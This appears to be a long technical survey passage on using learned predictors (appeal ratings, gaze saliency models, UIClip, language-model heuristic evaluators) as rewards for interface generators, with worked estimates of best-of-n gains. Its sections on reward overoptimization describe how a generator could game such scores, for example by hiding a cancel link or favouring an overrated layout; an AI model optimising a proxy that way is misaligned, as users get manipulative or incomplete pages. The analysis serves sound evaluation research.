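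We can again only infer what a generator would learn from first-impression ratings, but the LabintheWild results suggest that its pages would become fairly colourful and rather simple. Appeal fell much more steeply above the preferred complexity than below it, so when the preferred level is uncertain, a generator would do better to show too little than too much.

On a page for paying a gas bill, optimizing for this score could mean removing the breakdown of charges, the due date and the alternative ways to pay, leaving a large picture and one bright button. The missing parts might move to further pages, which would add the navigation effort that SUPPLE's cost function included. The LabintheWild screenshots were 1024 by 768 pixels, so anything further down the page would not affect the score. The wording would also have little effect, because half a second is too short to read a paragraph.

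Like the tappability labels, these ratings have little bias towards engagement, but a different choice of label can introduce it. De Souza Lima and colleagues describe a network trained on 38,423 designs from a Chinese website for designers, with "likes" and saves as the measure of beauty. Those counts also depend on how many people saw a design and who made it. Bias can also come from the way beauty affects users. Reinecke and colleagues note that people are less likely to trust an unappealing site and more likely to leave it, so a generator that raised appeal would probably raise trust as well, whether or not the business behind the page deserved it. Hiding a "cancel" link would not lower the rating, and would make the page slightly simpler.

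First impressions are more useful as a secondary criterion. A developer could first discard every page on which people or agents fail to complete the task, then use a predictor trained on the intended audience's ratings to choose among the rest. This order prevents an attractive page from being chosen when it lacks information the task requires, such as a due date.

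## Saliency: predicting where people look

Readers can miss the due date on a bill if it is placed where they don't look. A saliency map is an image that shows how likely each part of a picture is to attract a viewer's gaze. Researchers make these maps from eye-tracking recordings and train neural networks to predict them. A developer can then use these networks to estimate what people will notice on a newly generated page.

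### From fixations to a map

In *UEyes*, Jiang, Leiva and colleagues (2023) recorded the gaze of 62 people looking at 1,980 screenshots, 495 each of web pages, desktop programs, phone apps and posters. Each screenshot stayed on a desktop monitor for seven seconds while an eye tracker below the monitor took 60 readings a second. The participants had no task and were told only to examine each image as they would in a corresponding real situation. Each participant saw 324 screenshots, so about ten people saw each one.

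The eye rests on one spot for a fraction of a second, which researchers call a fixation, and then jumps to the next. The participants made about 15 fixations per screenshot. To turn these into a map, a program places a soft-edged spot at each fixation, makes it brighter the longer the fixation lasted, and adds the spots together:

S(x, y) = sum over all fixations i of tᵢ · exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²).

Here tᵢ is the duration of fixation i, dᵢ is its distance from the point (x, y), and σ sets the width of the spots. UEyes has separate maps for the first second, the first three seconds and the full seven.

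### Predicting the map

UMSI, an earlier network for predicting such maps, condenses an image into features at several scales, works out what kind of design it is, and expands the features into a map. It had learned from crowd workers' cursor movements, which are slower and more deliberate than eye movements. Jiang and colleagues retrained it on 1,872 of their screenshots and tested it on the other 108. One of the penalties in this training was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

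KL = sum over all pixels of p · log(p / q),

where p is a pixel's share of the real gaze and q its share of the predicted gaze. The penalty is largest where people looked but the network predicted almost nothing.

AUC is the usual test score for saliency models, as it is for tappability models. Here it is roughly the probability that the model gives a higher score to a point people looked at than to one they did not look at, and random guessing gives 0.5.

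Retraining raised UMSI's AUC from 0.778 to 0.878. The team also built UMSI++, which trains on additional measures of fit.

| Network | AUC | Correlation with human map | KL divergence (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UMSI, original | 0.778 | 0.431 | 3.757 |
| UMSI, retrained | 0.878 | 0.699 | 2.676 |
| UMSI++ | 0.905 | 0.833 | 1.166 |

AUC depends only on how a map ranks the pixels. Two maps can have the same AUC even if one predicts that a warning will get 10% of the gaze and the other predicts 40%, a difference that matters to a developer who wants people to see the warning. Correlation and KL divergence are more informative for a reward, and UMSI++ is clearly better than the retrained UMSI on both.

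All the networks overestimated how much of the screen people look at, marking most text and images as salient when viewers had looked at only some of them. They also transferred poorly between kinds of interface. When UMSI++ was trained on phone screens alone, its AUC on desktop programs was 0.803, compared with 0.890 when it was trained on all four kinds. Accuracy would probably fall similarly if a generator began producing interfaces in a style missing from the training data.

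### Position and colour

People tend to look at the centre of a photograph, but the UEyes participants looked most at the upper-left quarter of all four kinds of design. Their gaze moved mainly to the right, perhaps because most of the screenshots were in English, and it made longer jumps to the right than down. They were also more likely to look at text than at images.

A network can improve its score by learning these general habits without learning much about individual pages. Retraining UMSI raised information gain, a measure intended to discount such habits, only from 3.18 to 3.38, so part of the improvement in AUC may come from learning to favour the upper left.

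The evidence on colour is weaker. Participants looked at areas slightly brighter than average, except on posters, but a statistical test found no reliable difference, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that colour does not significantly affect saliency. However, they tested only brightness, and they used Bartlett's test, which compares the spread of values rather than their averages. Their result is therefore little evidence either way on whether a red button on a grey page attracts the eye. Wang, Romero Davila and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding GUI Design in Computational Psychology*, cite earlier research suggesting that it would, because people searching a display look first at elements that differ from their surroundings in features such as colour or size.

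A generator rewarded for predicted gaze on an element could learn to move that element to the upper left. Whether people would actually look at it more depends on why they look there. *Understanding Visual Search in Graphical User Interfaces* suggests that people start searching in that corner because the target, or something that helps them find it, is often there. If so, the habit comes from existing designs, and it could fade if generators began to fill the corner with elements that don't help people search.

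### Asking general models

Developers would not need a specialised network if a general vision-language model could already predict gaze. In *UIGaze*, Song, Lee and Seo (2026) tested nine such models on the UEyes screenshots in April 2026. They asked each model for 30 to 50 points where people would look, each with an intensity, and blurred the points into a map using a σ of 40 pixels, the same as for the human maps. The models received no examples of gaze data. The table gives the average correlation with the human maps for five of the nine.

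| Model | First second | Three seconds | Seven seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.217 | 0.326 | 0.408 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.227 | 0.303 | 0.344 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.161 | 0.245 | 0.337 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.059 | 0.103 | 0.144 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | 0.078 | 0.101 | 0.086 |

The best of these results, a correlation of 0.408, is about level with the original UMSI and less than half that of UMSI++. The comparison is rough because the UMSI figures come from only 108 screenshots. GPT-5.4 did best on desktop programs (0.506) and worst on phone screens (0.369). Newer models may do better, and Song and colleagues suggest that examples in the prompt or fine-tuning on gaze data could also help.

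They conclude from the rising correlations that the models capture how people explore a page but not where they look first. The method may account for part of the rise, because a person makes only about two fixations in one second, whereas every model had to supply at least 30 points. A prediction spread over that many points will fit a longer viewing better.

UI-TARS, a computer-use agent, came last. Its correlation with human gaze on phone screens was practically zero (−0.008), so if such an agent finds a "cancel" link, that is weak evidence that a person would notice it.

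### Rearranging a layout for predicted gaze

People differ in how they look at a page. Some UEyes participants reported starting with images, others with text or titles. *EyeFormer* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that predicts a scanpath, a sequence of fixations with the position and duration of each. The model can adapt to one person after seeing 50 recordings of that person's gaze, and the team used it to rearrange interfaces. They trained it on UEyes by reinforcement learning. The reward was higher when the predicted path resembled a real one and when a new fixation landed on a salient area that the path had not covered.

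To rearrange an interface, a designer supplies a layout and names at least three elements in the order in which people should look at them. An optimiser then changes the positions and sizes of the elements while keeping them neatly packed and aligned. It accepts only layouts where the predicted path visits the chosen elements first and in the right order. Among these it selects the layout with the largest

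t₁ + t₂ + … + t_M,

the total predicted duration of the fixations on the chosen elements before the gaze moves to anything else.

The team reports results for two designs, using a model of each of the 62 UEyes participants. In one design, a single layout for everyone led 56 of the 62 modelled viewers through the elements in order and held their gaze for an average of 1.29 seconds out of seven. Layouts tailored to each viewer led all 62 through in order and held their gaze for 1.86 seconds, 44% longer. In the other design, tailoring raised the number of viewers who followed the order from 46 to 61 and the gaze time from 2.75 to 3.19 seconds.

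These figures come from the same model that guided the optimiser, so they show that the optimiser can raise the predicted time, but not that real people would look for longer. The 44% seems especially doubtful. On real recordings, the model's average distance from a viewer's actual scanpath was 4.06 after fitting to that viewer and 4.15 after fitting to someone else, a difference of only about 2%. Selecting the layout with the highest prediction also favours layouts whose predictions are too high. The obvious test would be a new eye-tracking session with the rearranged layouts.

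Wang and colleagues wrote rules by hand instead of using a learned gaze model. Elements have a uniform size unless the designer marks one as salient, and a solver looks for the layout that best satisfies such rules along with others for alignment, grouping and colour harmony. Designers can read the rules to see why the solver chose a layout. Participants rated the visual quality of the results above that of random layouts and layouts based on simpler rules, but these ratings don't show whether participants noticed the marked elements sooner.

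### Looking with a purpose

People usually open a bill with a task in mind, and few look at it freely for seven seconds. Emami, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Design Decisions in Scanpath Modeling*, distinguish bottom-up saliency, which applies to short periods of free viewing, from top-down saliency, which applies when people have a task. The difference is large enough to matter when saliency is used as a reward. *Understanding Visual Search in Graphical User Interfaces* compared free viewing with searching for a target and found them "distinctly different". Searchers first guess where the target is, often looking at the top-left corner, then scan according to the page's structure and the target's features, and finally confirm that the target is present or absent.

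Behaviour also depends a great deal on the task. In *RecGaze* (2025), 87 people selected films from screens with rows of titles. They took 43.9 seconds on average to choose something from their favourite genre, but 11.6 seconds to find a particular film.

A long look can therefore come from interest or confusion, and EyeFormer's objective counts it as success in either case. Someone browsing may linger on a film because it appeals to them, while someone looking for a due date may linger on a sentence because it is hard to understand.

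For the bill, a better reward would be the predicted time a person needs to find the amount and the date, with shorter times scoring higher. This is close to what ISO calls efficiency. *SeekUI*, a model by Guo and colleagues (2026), could help predict that time. It uses a vision-language model to predict eye movements during search, outperforms earlier models on several kinds of interface, and reproduces the pattern of guessing, scanning and confirming. However, someone still has to specify what people are looking for.

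### Choosing what people should see

Predicted ratings of beauty have an obvious direction, since a developer would normally want them to be higher. A saliency map has no such direction. The shares of gaze across a page always add up to 1, so one region can gain only if another loses, and someone has to decide which region should gain. A general form of the reward is

reward = sum over all regions of (weight × predicted share of gaze).

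Suppose an online pharmacy's page for a painkiller has a dosage warning and an advertisement for vitamins, and a generator has produced two layouts.

| | Warning | Advertisement | Everything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layout A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Layout B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

If the warning has a weight of 1 and everything else 0, layout A wins by 0.30 to 0.10. If the advertisement has the weight instead, layout B wins by the same margin. A weight of −1 on the warning would reward the generator for hiding it, and Emami and colleagues mention making a component attract less attention as one use of saliency predictions. The predictor is the same in all three cases and could be perfectly accurate in each. Only the weights reflect a judgement about what is good for the customer, so better gaze data can't correct a bad choice of weights.

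*EyeFormer* proposes both kinds of use: directing people to the most important parts of an interface to improve usability, and placing advertisements so that they drive people towards "clicking or buying". The recordings have no bias towards engagement, but a company that adjusted the weights until sales rose would introduce one, and could then use visual emphasis to manipulate people.

Maximising even a well-chosen target can make a page worse. The simplest way to maximise the warning's share is to enlarge the warning and remove everything else, including the price and the list of ingredients. Setting a minimum share instead would avoid this and leave the generator free to design the rest of the page for the customer's task. The developer would still have to ask customers what the warning said, since people can look at a sentence without understanding it.

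## UIClip: a quality score learned from damaged web pages

Beauty ratings, gaze recordings and most tappability labels require people to look at every screen, which has limited most of those datasets to a few thousand screens. Wu, Peng and colleagues wanted millions of examples, reasoning that human designers also need years of practice to develop their intuition. They used a program to damage ordinary web pages, then trained a model called UIClip on pairs of original and damaged pages. Assuming the damaged version is worse, each pair can be labeled automatically.

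### Spoiling pages on purpose

A crawler visited nearly 300,000 web pages, simulating a phone, a tablet or a desktop computer. It took a screenshot of each page, ran up to three randomly chosen scripts inside it, and took another screenshot. The scripts change the page in ways that violate the team's four principles of visual design, which include contrast and alignment.

| Target | What the scripts do |
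| --- | --- |
| Colour | Swap colours between elements, or add random noise to the colour values |
| Fonts | Swap text sizes, for example between subheadings and body text, or add noise to them |
| Contrast | Move the text colour closer to the background colour, or the reverse |
| Spacing | Add noise to the margins and padding |
| Layout | Change how elements flow, for example from horizontal to vertical |
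| Complexity | Remove some images, text or styling at random |

The resulting dataset, JitterWeb, has 2.3 million examples, or about eight per page. Each screenshot is paired with a text that starts with "ui screenshot", continues with "well-designed" or "poor design", names any faults the scripts introduced, and ends with a caption of what the page shows. Other models wrote the caption from the original screenshot, and the damaged versions reuse it because the damage might have interfered with captioning.

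Some of the labels are wrong. Wu, Peng and colleagues looked at 100 damaged pages and found 9 that were about as good as the originals. A more serious limitation is that "well-designed" means only that the scripts did not alter the page, so an ugly original is also labeled well-designed. Because each pair consists of two versions of the same page, the data also contain no comparisons between different designs for the same purpose. A developer choosing between generated pages needs those comparisons.

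The faults also differ from those in real interfaces. Cramped margins may be very common in real apps, for example, but spacing is only one of the things the scripts change, and no script puts the information on a page in a confusing order.

### Asking designers as well

To cover comparisons between different designs, the team collected a second, much smaller dataset called BetterApp. It combined screenshots of iPhone and Android apps, design mock-ups, and pages written by Mixtral, an open language model. A program used captions to group similar screens, such as login screens, and kept real and generated screens in separate groups.

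Twelve designers compared pairs of screens within these groups. Some had up to eight years of industry experience, while others had mainly taken graduate courses in interface design. For each pair, a designer wrote one caption that fitted both screens, chose the better screen and marked which of the four principles had decided the choice. The team discarded pairs that no single caption could describe, leaving 892 of about 1,200.

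All twelve designers first rated the same ten pairs, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37, which is well above chance but far from full agreement. The team then distributed pairs at random, so most labels presumably record one designer's choice. The team used 618 of the 892 pairs for training, 73 for tuning and 201 for the final test.

### From a screenshot to a score

UIClip starts from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on about 400 million captioned images from the internet. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of 512 numbers, and another turns text into a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a number that is high when the text fits the image. The version UIClip uses has 151 million parameters, which is small by current standards, so running it on many candidates takes little compute.

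Training began with CLIP's original objective on JitterWeb. In each batch, the model learned to match 128 screenshots with their 128 texts. This teaches the model little about quality, because a batch rarely contains two versions of the same page. The model can usually match a screenshot of a shoe shop's page with its text by the shoes alone, without using the words "well-designed".

The team therefore added training on pairs. Let v⁺ be the numbers for the better screenshot, v⁻ those for the worse one, and w those for the text that describes a well-designed version of the page. The two scores are s⁺ = v⁺ · w and s⁻ = v⁻ · w, and the loss is

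loss = −ln( e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + e^(s⁻)) ) = ln(1 + e^−(s⁺ − s⁻)).

The model turns the two scores into a probability that it ranks the pair correctly, and training raises that probability. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the better page scores 2 points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, a single score has no meaning under this loss.

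The team then repeated both kinds of training on the BetterApp pairs. This produced three main versions of UIClip: one trained only to match captions, one also trained on damaged pairs, and one trained on the designers' choices as well.

To score a new page, a developer supplies a screenshot and a caption. For a page where people pay a gas bill, the caption would be "ui screenshot. well-designed. page for paying a gas bill". The score measures how well the screenshot matches the caption, so it reflects both whether the page looks good and whether it looks like a page for paying a gas bill.

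The scoring code from BigLab, the group that released the model, can largely separate them. It computes a second match with "poor design" in place of "well-designed" and reports

e^(100a) / (e^(100a) + e^(100b)),

where a and b are the two matches on a scale from −1 to 1. A page about the wrong subject matches both texts less well, so the subject mostly cancels out. The factor of 100 makes this version of the score saturate quickly. A lead of 0.01 for "well-designed" gives 0.73, and a lead of 0.05 already gives 0.993. This doesn't matter for picking the top candidate, but a training method that uses the size of the reward would find little difference between two good pages.

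UIClip was trained on texts that included the names of the faults, so it can also suggest what is wrong with a page. It checks whether adding a phrase such as "bad text sizing" to the "poor design" text improves its match to the page. It can't locate the fault on the page.

### How often it picks the better screen

The test used 201 pairs from JitterWeb and the 201 held-out pairs from BetterApp. The table shows the share of all 402 pairs in which each model picked the better screen.

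| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| UIClip, caption matching only | 65.42% |
| UIClip, with damaged pairs | 75.12% |
| UIClip, with damaged pairs and designers' pairs | 73.88% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 54.59% |
| GPT-4V | 51.58% |

The 75.12% averages two very different results. The version trained on damaged pairs was right on 87.1% of the JitterWeb pairs, which implies about 63% on the designers' pairs. Wu, Peng and colleagues also split the designers' pairs by origin. Accuracy was 67.65% on generated screens, many of which had visible faults, and 57.89% on real apps, which were often professionally designed.

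These percentages are 46 of 68 pairs for generated screens and 77 of 133 for real apps. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence intervals are about 56% to 78% for generated screens and 49% to 66% for real apps, so the model may have done no better than guessing on real apps. Together, the counts give 61% of the designers' pairs rather than 63%, so these results probably come from the version that had also trained on designers' choices.

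That extra training seems to have made no difference. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 75.12% to 73.88%, which Wu, Peng and colleagues attribute to a lack of data, but the gap is only five pairs out of 402. The experiment shows that 618 choices by designers are too few to produce a large improvement, but not whether such choices help or hurt.

Unmodified CLIP did worst. It associated some kinds of damage with better design, including dark backgrounds that made the text unreadable. Used as a reward on such pages, CLIP would be worse than random numbers because it would consistently push a generator towards unreadable text. This is a reason to test a general image model on interfaces before using it to judge design.

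The large vision-language models of early 2024 performed close to chance. GPT-4V declined to answer about 10% of the questions. If the scoring counted those refusals as errors, it was right on about 57% of the pairs it did answer. Bougie and colleagues report that newer models used without examples did little better, with GPT-5 at 55.36% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.71%, while their own fine-tuned PerceptUI reached 79.28%. Their table presents all these figures as accuracy on BetterApp, but its UIClip figures are averages over both test sets, so the comparison is hard to interpret. The low figures for general models also seem inconsistent with AUV-Bench, where one such model usually identified the damaged page, though that test included only perceptible damage.

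Training on damaged pairs produced the version that rated quality most accurately, but it also made the model worse at matching screenshots to descriptions. The team had each version rank all the test screenshots by how well they matched a description, and averaged 1 divided by the rank of the right one. On app screens, the caption-matching version scored 0.385, unmodified CLIP 0.253, and the version trained on damaged pairs only 0.096. This weakness does little harm when all the candidates answer the same request, but a generator trained against that version could earn a high score with a tidy page that ignored half of the request.

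### Screens from stronger generators

In 2024, generated pages often had overlapping or illegible text. Better generators make fewer such mistakes, which makes UIClip's comparisons harder. In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), 20 professional designers judged the same 600 pairs of phone screens, which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated from 100 descriptions. Both screens in a pair came from the same description, as they would in best-of-n selection.

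UIClip agreed with a designer's choice 55.07% of the time, compared with 57.70% for GPT-5 and 46.68% for unmodified CLIP. The researchers used the caption-matching version of UIClip, so part of the drop from the 2024 figures may be due to the version rather than the screens.

The designers also disagreed with one another. Two of them chose the same screen on 62.4% of the pairs (alpha 0.25), and this limits what any single score can achieve. If a share q of designers prefers one screen, two randomly chosen designers agree with probability

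q² + (1 − q)².

Setting this to 0.624 gives q = 0.75. A score that always matched the majority's choice would agree with an individual designer 75% of the time if every pair were equally contested, and less often if some pairs were more contested than others. UIClip is well below this limit, though the limit is low.

Agreement was 72% on forms but only 54% to 57% on login, camera, media player and terms pages. When Peng and colleagues asked designers to explain their choices on the most contested pairs, some preferred a calm page with few options and others a dense one. Some thought dark themes looked premium, while others trusted light ones more.

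Fine-tuning UIClip on designers' choices helped a little. A version trained on one designer's 360 choices predicted that designer's other choices with 60.16% accuracy, compared with 57.45% for a version trained on 7,200 choices from all 20 designers. Personal data were therefore more useful than twenty times as much pooled data, though neither version was close to reliable.

### What 224 pixels leave out

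CLIP accepts only square images of 224 by 224 pixels. UIClip therefore shrinks the screenshot until its shorter side is 224 pixels, covers the image with overlapping squares along its longer side, and averages the lists of 512 numbers computed from the squares.

A desktop screenshot of 1280 by 800 pixels is shrunk to 358 by 224, or 28% of its original width and height, and two squares cover it. Text that was 14 pixels high ends up about 4 pixels high, too small to read. UIClip may still detect a grey band where the text is, and perhaps that the band is too pale. On a screenshot of a whole page, 1280 pixels wide and 5000 high, the same text would be about 2.5 pixels high. Text on phone screenshots stays larger because the screens are narrow. At a width of 390 pixels, 14-pixel text shrinks to about 8 pixels.

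Averaging dilutes local faults. If four squares cover a long page and one contains a badly broken form, the three sound squares keep the average high, even though the form may be the only part that matters to the customer.

Suppose two versions of a sign-up page differ only in one line of small print. One version says "cancel at any time", and the other mentions a twelve-month contract in a line of the same length and colour. UIClip would give desktop screenshots of the two almost the same score, so it could miss deceptive design of this kind. The damage scripts can remove text, so UIClip might penalise a page where a missing line left a visible gap, but a page designed without the line would have no gap.

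Like any score computed from one screenshot, UIClip's also misses behaviour and the flow between screens. Four tidy pages score equally well whether they make up a cancellation process or serve any other purpose. Wu, Peng and colleagues suggest combining the model with software that explores an app. Gao, Reinecke and colleagues later extended the method of deliberately damaging interfaces to their behaviour.

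UIClip's labels, like those for tappability and beauty, have little bias towards engagement, but the model offers almost no protection against a manipulative page that looks neat.

### What best-of-5 selection gains

Wu, Peng and colleagues built a small demo that uses UIClip to choose among generated interfaces. The user describes an interface, and a language model such as GPT-3.5 or Mixtral writes five versions of it. A browser renders each one, with placeholders for missing images, and UIClip ranks the screenshots. In their published example, the top-ranked page was not the one the language model produced first. They did not test whether users preferred the selected pages, but the accuracy figures allow an estimate.

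Suppose that the candidates' scores and their true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, and that the designers' labels are right. For two random candidates, the differences in score and in quality then also have correlation r. The pairwise accuracy p is the probability that these two differences have the same sign, and for normal variables that probability is

p = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, so r = sin(π(p − 1/2)).

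An accuracy of 50% gives r = 0, and 100% gives r = 1. For the generated screens, r = sin(π × 0.1765) = 0.53.

If score and quality are jointly normal with correlation r, a candidate whose score is one standard deviation above the mean has, on average, a quality r standard deviations above the mean. The highest of five random scores is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, so keeping the highest-scoring of five candidates gives an expected quality gain of 1.163r standard deviations. For 32 candidates, the gain is 2.07r.

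| Screens | Pairwise accuracy | r | Gain, best of 5 | Gain, best of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any, with a perfect score | 100% | 1 | 1.16 | 2.07 |
| Generated screens in BetterApp | 67.65% | 0.53 | 0.61 | 1.09 |
| Real apps in BetterApp | 57.89% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Screens by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.07% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

A gain of 0.61 moves the result from the middle of the generator's range to about the 73rd percentile, and a gain of 0.18 moves it to the 57th. For a generator like those of 2024, the improvement is worth generating four extra pages. With a stronger generator, producing 32 pages improves the result less than producing five and choosing perfectly between two or three of them would.

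The headline accuracy of 75.12% is the wrong input for the formula, where it would give a gain of 0.83. Half of the pairs it was measured on involve damaged pages, and no generator produces candidates by running the scripts that damaged them. Even the accuracy for generated screens is uncertain, since its confidence interval corresponds to gains from about 0.2 to 0.9.

The labels are imperfect because designers disagree. If each designer's judgement combines shared standards and personal taste, both normally distributed, an alpha of 0.37 implies a correlation of about 0.55 between two designers' judgements. Dividing r by the square root of 0.55 gives the score's correlation with the shared standards alone. Measured against those standards, the best-of-5 gains rise to about 0.83 on generated screens and 0.39 on real apps. The correction is based on ten pairs, so it mainly shows that noisy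 labels make a score look worse than it is.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) derives a similar link between accuracy and the result of best-of-n selection, assuming the score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. A developer moving from selection to training should worry about the independence assumption.

### Training against the score

Under the normal assumption, each additional standard deviation of score raises expected quality by r standard deviations, however high the score already is. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that optimising the score also optimises quality if quality and error are both normal and the error varies less than the quality, even though the correlation between score and quality falls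 towards zero at the extreme.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) argues that if independent normal noise were the only flaw in the learned reward, true reward would rise whenever the learned reward did. In the paper's experiments, true reward did not always rise, so the learned reward must have had another flaw.

One likely reason is that a predictor makes its errors on particular kinds of page. Suppose that 1% of a generator's pages use a certain layout, say a large photograph above three identical cards, and that UIClip overrates this layout whatever the page is for. Among five random candidates, the layout has about a 5% chance of appearing, so the error rarely matters. During reinforcement learning, however, the layout earns a high reward each time it appears, so the generator produces it more often, until an error that was rare when the researchers measured UIClip's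 accuracy affects most pages. Wu, Peng and colleagues also acknowledge the reverse error, that UIClip can misjudge designs that deliberately break with convention.

UIClip's accuracy would probably fall even if the generator found no such layout. UIClip is best at detecting the kinds of fault its scripts introduced, such as faint text and irregular spacing. A generator trained against it should learn to avoid these faults, which would improve its designs. The remaining candidates would then differ mainly in much the same ways as real apps, and UIClip was right at most 58% of the time when comparing those. The reward would then be largely error, so further training would mostly optimise for that error.

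Wu, Peng and colleagues proposed using UIClip as a reward for reinforcement learning but did not run the experiment. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues later used it to train generators. Anyone who trains a generator this way can measure p again on the pages it produces. About 300 fresh comparisons would usually be enough to distinguish an accuracy of 58% from guessing. The designers who ranked pairs for Wu, Swearngin and colleagues averaged 4.8 a minute, so one person could make 300 comparisons in about an hour.

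## Language models as heuristic evaluators

UIClip can attach only a few stock phrases to its score, such as "bad text sizing". A general language model can check an interface against a list of design principles and describe each fault in a sentence. This is heuristic evaluation with a model in place of the expert. The method needs no training data, and a developer can change what the model checks by editing the list. Many researchers use ten heuristics that usability specialist Jakob Nielsen helped to develop in the 1990s, which include "visibility of system status" and "error prevention".

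### From guidelines to located faults

In *Generating Automatic Feedback on UI Mockups with Large Language Models*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) built an early heuristic evaluator based on a language model, as a plugin for the interface design program Figma. The GPT-4 model they used accepted only text, so the plugin turned each mock-up into a tree of groups and elements, with the type, wording, position, size and colour of each.

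GPT-4 was first given the tree and the guidelines, and it listed the violations. In response to a second prompt, it rewrote each violation as advice that covered what the guideline expects, how the design falls short and how to fix it. Every element in the tree had an identifier, so the plugin could draw a box around the one at fault. If a designer dismissed a suggestion, the plugin included it in the next prompt as an example of a mistake. For five of the twelve designers who used the plugin, GPT-4 still sometimes repeated a dismissed suggestion under a different guideline.

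GPT-4's evaluations were much more helpful when it was given the written guidelines. On 12 mock-ups, it reported 63 violations with the guidelines, and the researchers considered 38 of them helpful. Without the guidelines, it reported 50, of which they considered 14 helpful.

The tree also caused errors. For example, GPT-4 reported that photos overlapped when only their invisible bounding boxes did. Most later systems use a screenshot instead, which avoids this problem but requires the model to recognise the elements itself.

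### Accuracy falls as the design improves

Three designers rated GPT-4's suggestions for 51 mock-ups and judged 52% accurate, 19% partially accurate and 29% inaccurate. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance (Fleiss' kappa 0.11), so the percentages might have been quite different with other designers.

Twelve experts then inspected the 12 mock-ups by hand, six to each mock-up. Together, the experts and GPT-4 found 100 distinct violations. GPT-4's recall was 38%, slightly above the average expert's 34%, but its precision was 60%, compared with 83% for the average expert. The experts together found 91 of the 100 violations.

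Another group of 12 designers used the plugin to revise mock-ups and then ran it again. The share of suggestions they rated accurate fell from 52% in the first round to 39% in later rounds, and the share rated inaccurate rose from 20% to 35%.

A drop like this is expected even if the model inspects every version equally well. The 12 mock-ups had about eight real violations each, and GPT-4 reported about three of them and two false ones. If a designer repairs those three, and GPT-4 then finds 38% of the remaining five and again raises two false alarms, only about half of its suggestions are right, down from 60%. A generator that improves would have the same effect, as with UIClip.

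### Showing the model what designers write

In *UICrit*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected critiques that a model could use as examples. Seven designers reviewed 983 Android screens from Rico, with one designer per screen. Six of the seven had two years of professional experience or less. They wrote critiques, marked the area each one referred to, and rated the screen's aesthetics, usability and overall quality. They also checked comments on the same screens from Gemini Pro Vision, a model from December 2023, and accepted only 776 of 5,927 (13.1%). This rate may be low partly because the screens came from published apps, whereas the Figma mock-ups had been chosen because they had room for improvement.

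The finished dataset has 3,059 critiques, three-quarters of them from the designers alone. To evaluate a new screen, the system's prompt included the eight screens in the dataset most similar to it in both appearance and task, along with their critiques. The system measured similarity with CLIP, the model UIClip is based on. In small trials, examples chosen this way worked better than random ones.

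Six other design experts then judged comments on six screens, some generated without examples, some generated with examples, and some written by the dataset's designers. They gave a valid comment 1 point, a partially valid one 0.5 and an invalid one 0.

| Source of comments | Number of comments | Average quality | Total points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini, no examples | 29 | 0.31 | 9.0 |
| Gemini, eight similar examples | 14 | 0.48 | 6.7 |
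| Designers | 17 | 0.75 | 12.8 |

The examples raised the average quality of Gemini's comments by 55%, but total quality (the average multiplied by the number of comments) fell by about a quarter. The examples seem to have made Gemini more selective without helping it notice more. The experts' agreement was fair at best (kappa 0.29), and even the designers' comments received only three quarters of the possible points.

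*UICrit* proposes using its critiques and ratings to train a reward model for interface generators. Only one designer reviewed each screen, so such a model would learn the seven designers' tastes with no way to separate them from shared standards.

### Against five practitioners

*Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) compared GPT-4's heuristic evaluations of two phone apps, one for finding rental flats and one for learning languages, with those of experienced practitioners. GPT-4 received screenshots in the order a user would see them. With the researchers' first prompt, it often praised the design instead of finding faults, for example by calling the icons "intuitive". In the final prompt, they asked for at least two problems per heuristic, each with a reason and a severity from 0 (not a problem) to 4 (a catastrophe that must be fixed before release). They covered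 five heuristics at a time because longer answers were cut off.

To measure how much GPT-4 and the practitioners had each found, the researchers needed a list of all the issues in each app. They pooled GPT-4's findings with those of the ten practitioners, five per app, and added issues found by five trained research assistants. They then merged duplicates, agreed on a severity for each issue and excluded those rated 0. This left 133 issues in the rental app and 113 in the language app.

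| | GPT-4 | Five practitioners combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issues found, rental app | 73% | 57% |
| Issues found, language app | 77% | 63% |
| Findings rejected as non-problems, both apps | 95 | 9 |
| Share of findings accepted, both apps | 66% | 94% |
| Issues spanning several screens | 6 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Issues of severity 4 | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

GPT-4's coverage is impressive given that a single practitioner found only 17% or 18% of the issues on average, but the method favours GPT-4. The list of issues includes GPT-4's own findings, so every accepted issue that only GPT-4 found lowers the practitioners' percentage. GPT-4 also had a quota of two problems per heuristic, while the published example of the practitioners' instructions does not include one. Nobody watched users attempt the tasks, so the issues evaluators listed may differ from those that would have stopped a user.

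GPT-4 did worst on issues that require comparing screens. For example, it missed that the language app used "courses", "collections", "lessons" and "sessions" inconsistently. Many of its rejected findings came from misreading the picture or lacking knowledge of app conventions. It criticised the phone's own Wi-Fi icon as if it belonged to the app, and recommended making "Log in" the main button on a screen meant for new users.

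GPT-4 reported about 94% of the same issues on repeated runs over three months in 2024. This consistency is convenient for designers, but the false alarms probably recur too, so a generator could learn to change its designs to avoid them.

The study also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. These models found 57% to 59% of the issues, using a prompt the researchers had developed on GPT-4.

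### Predicting what people would say

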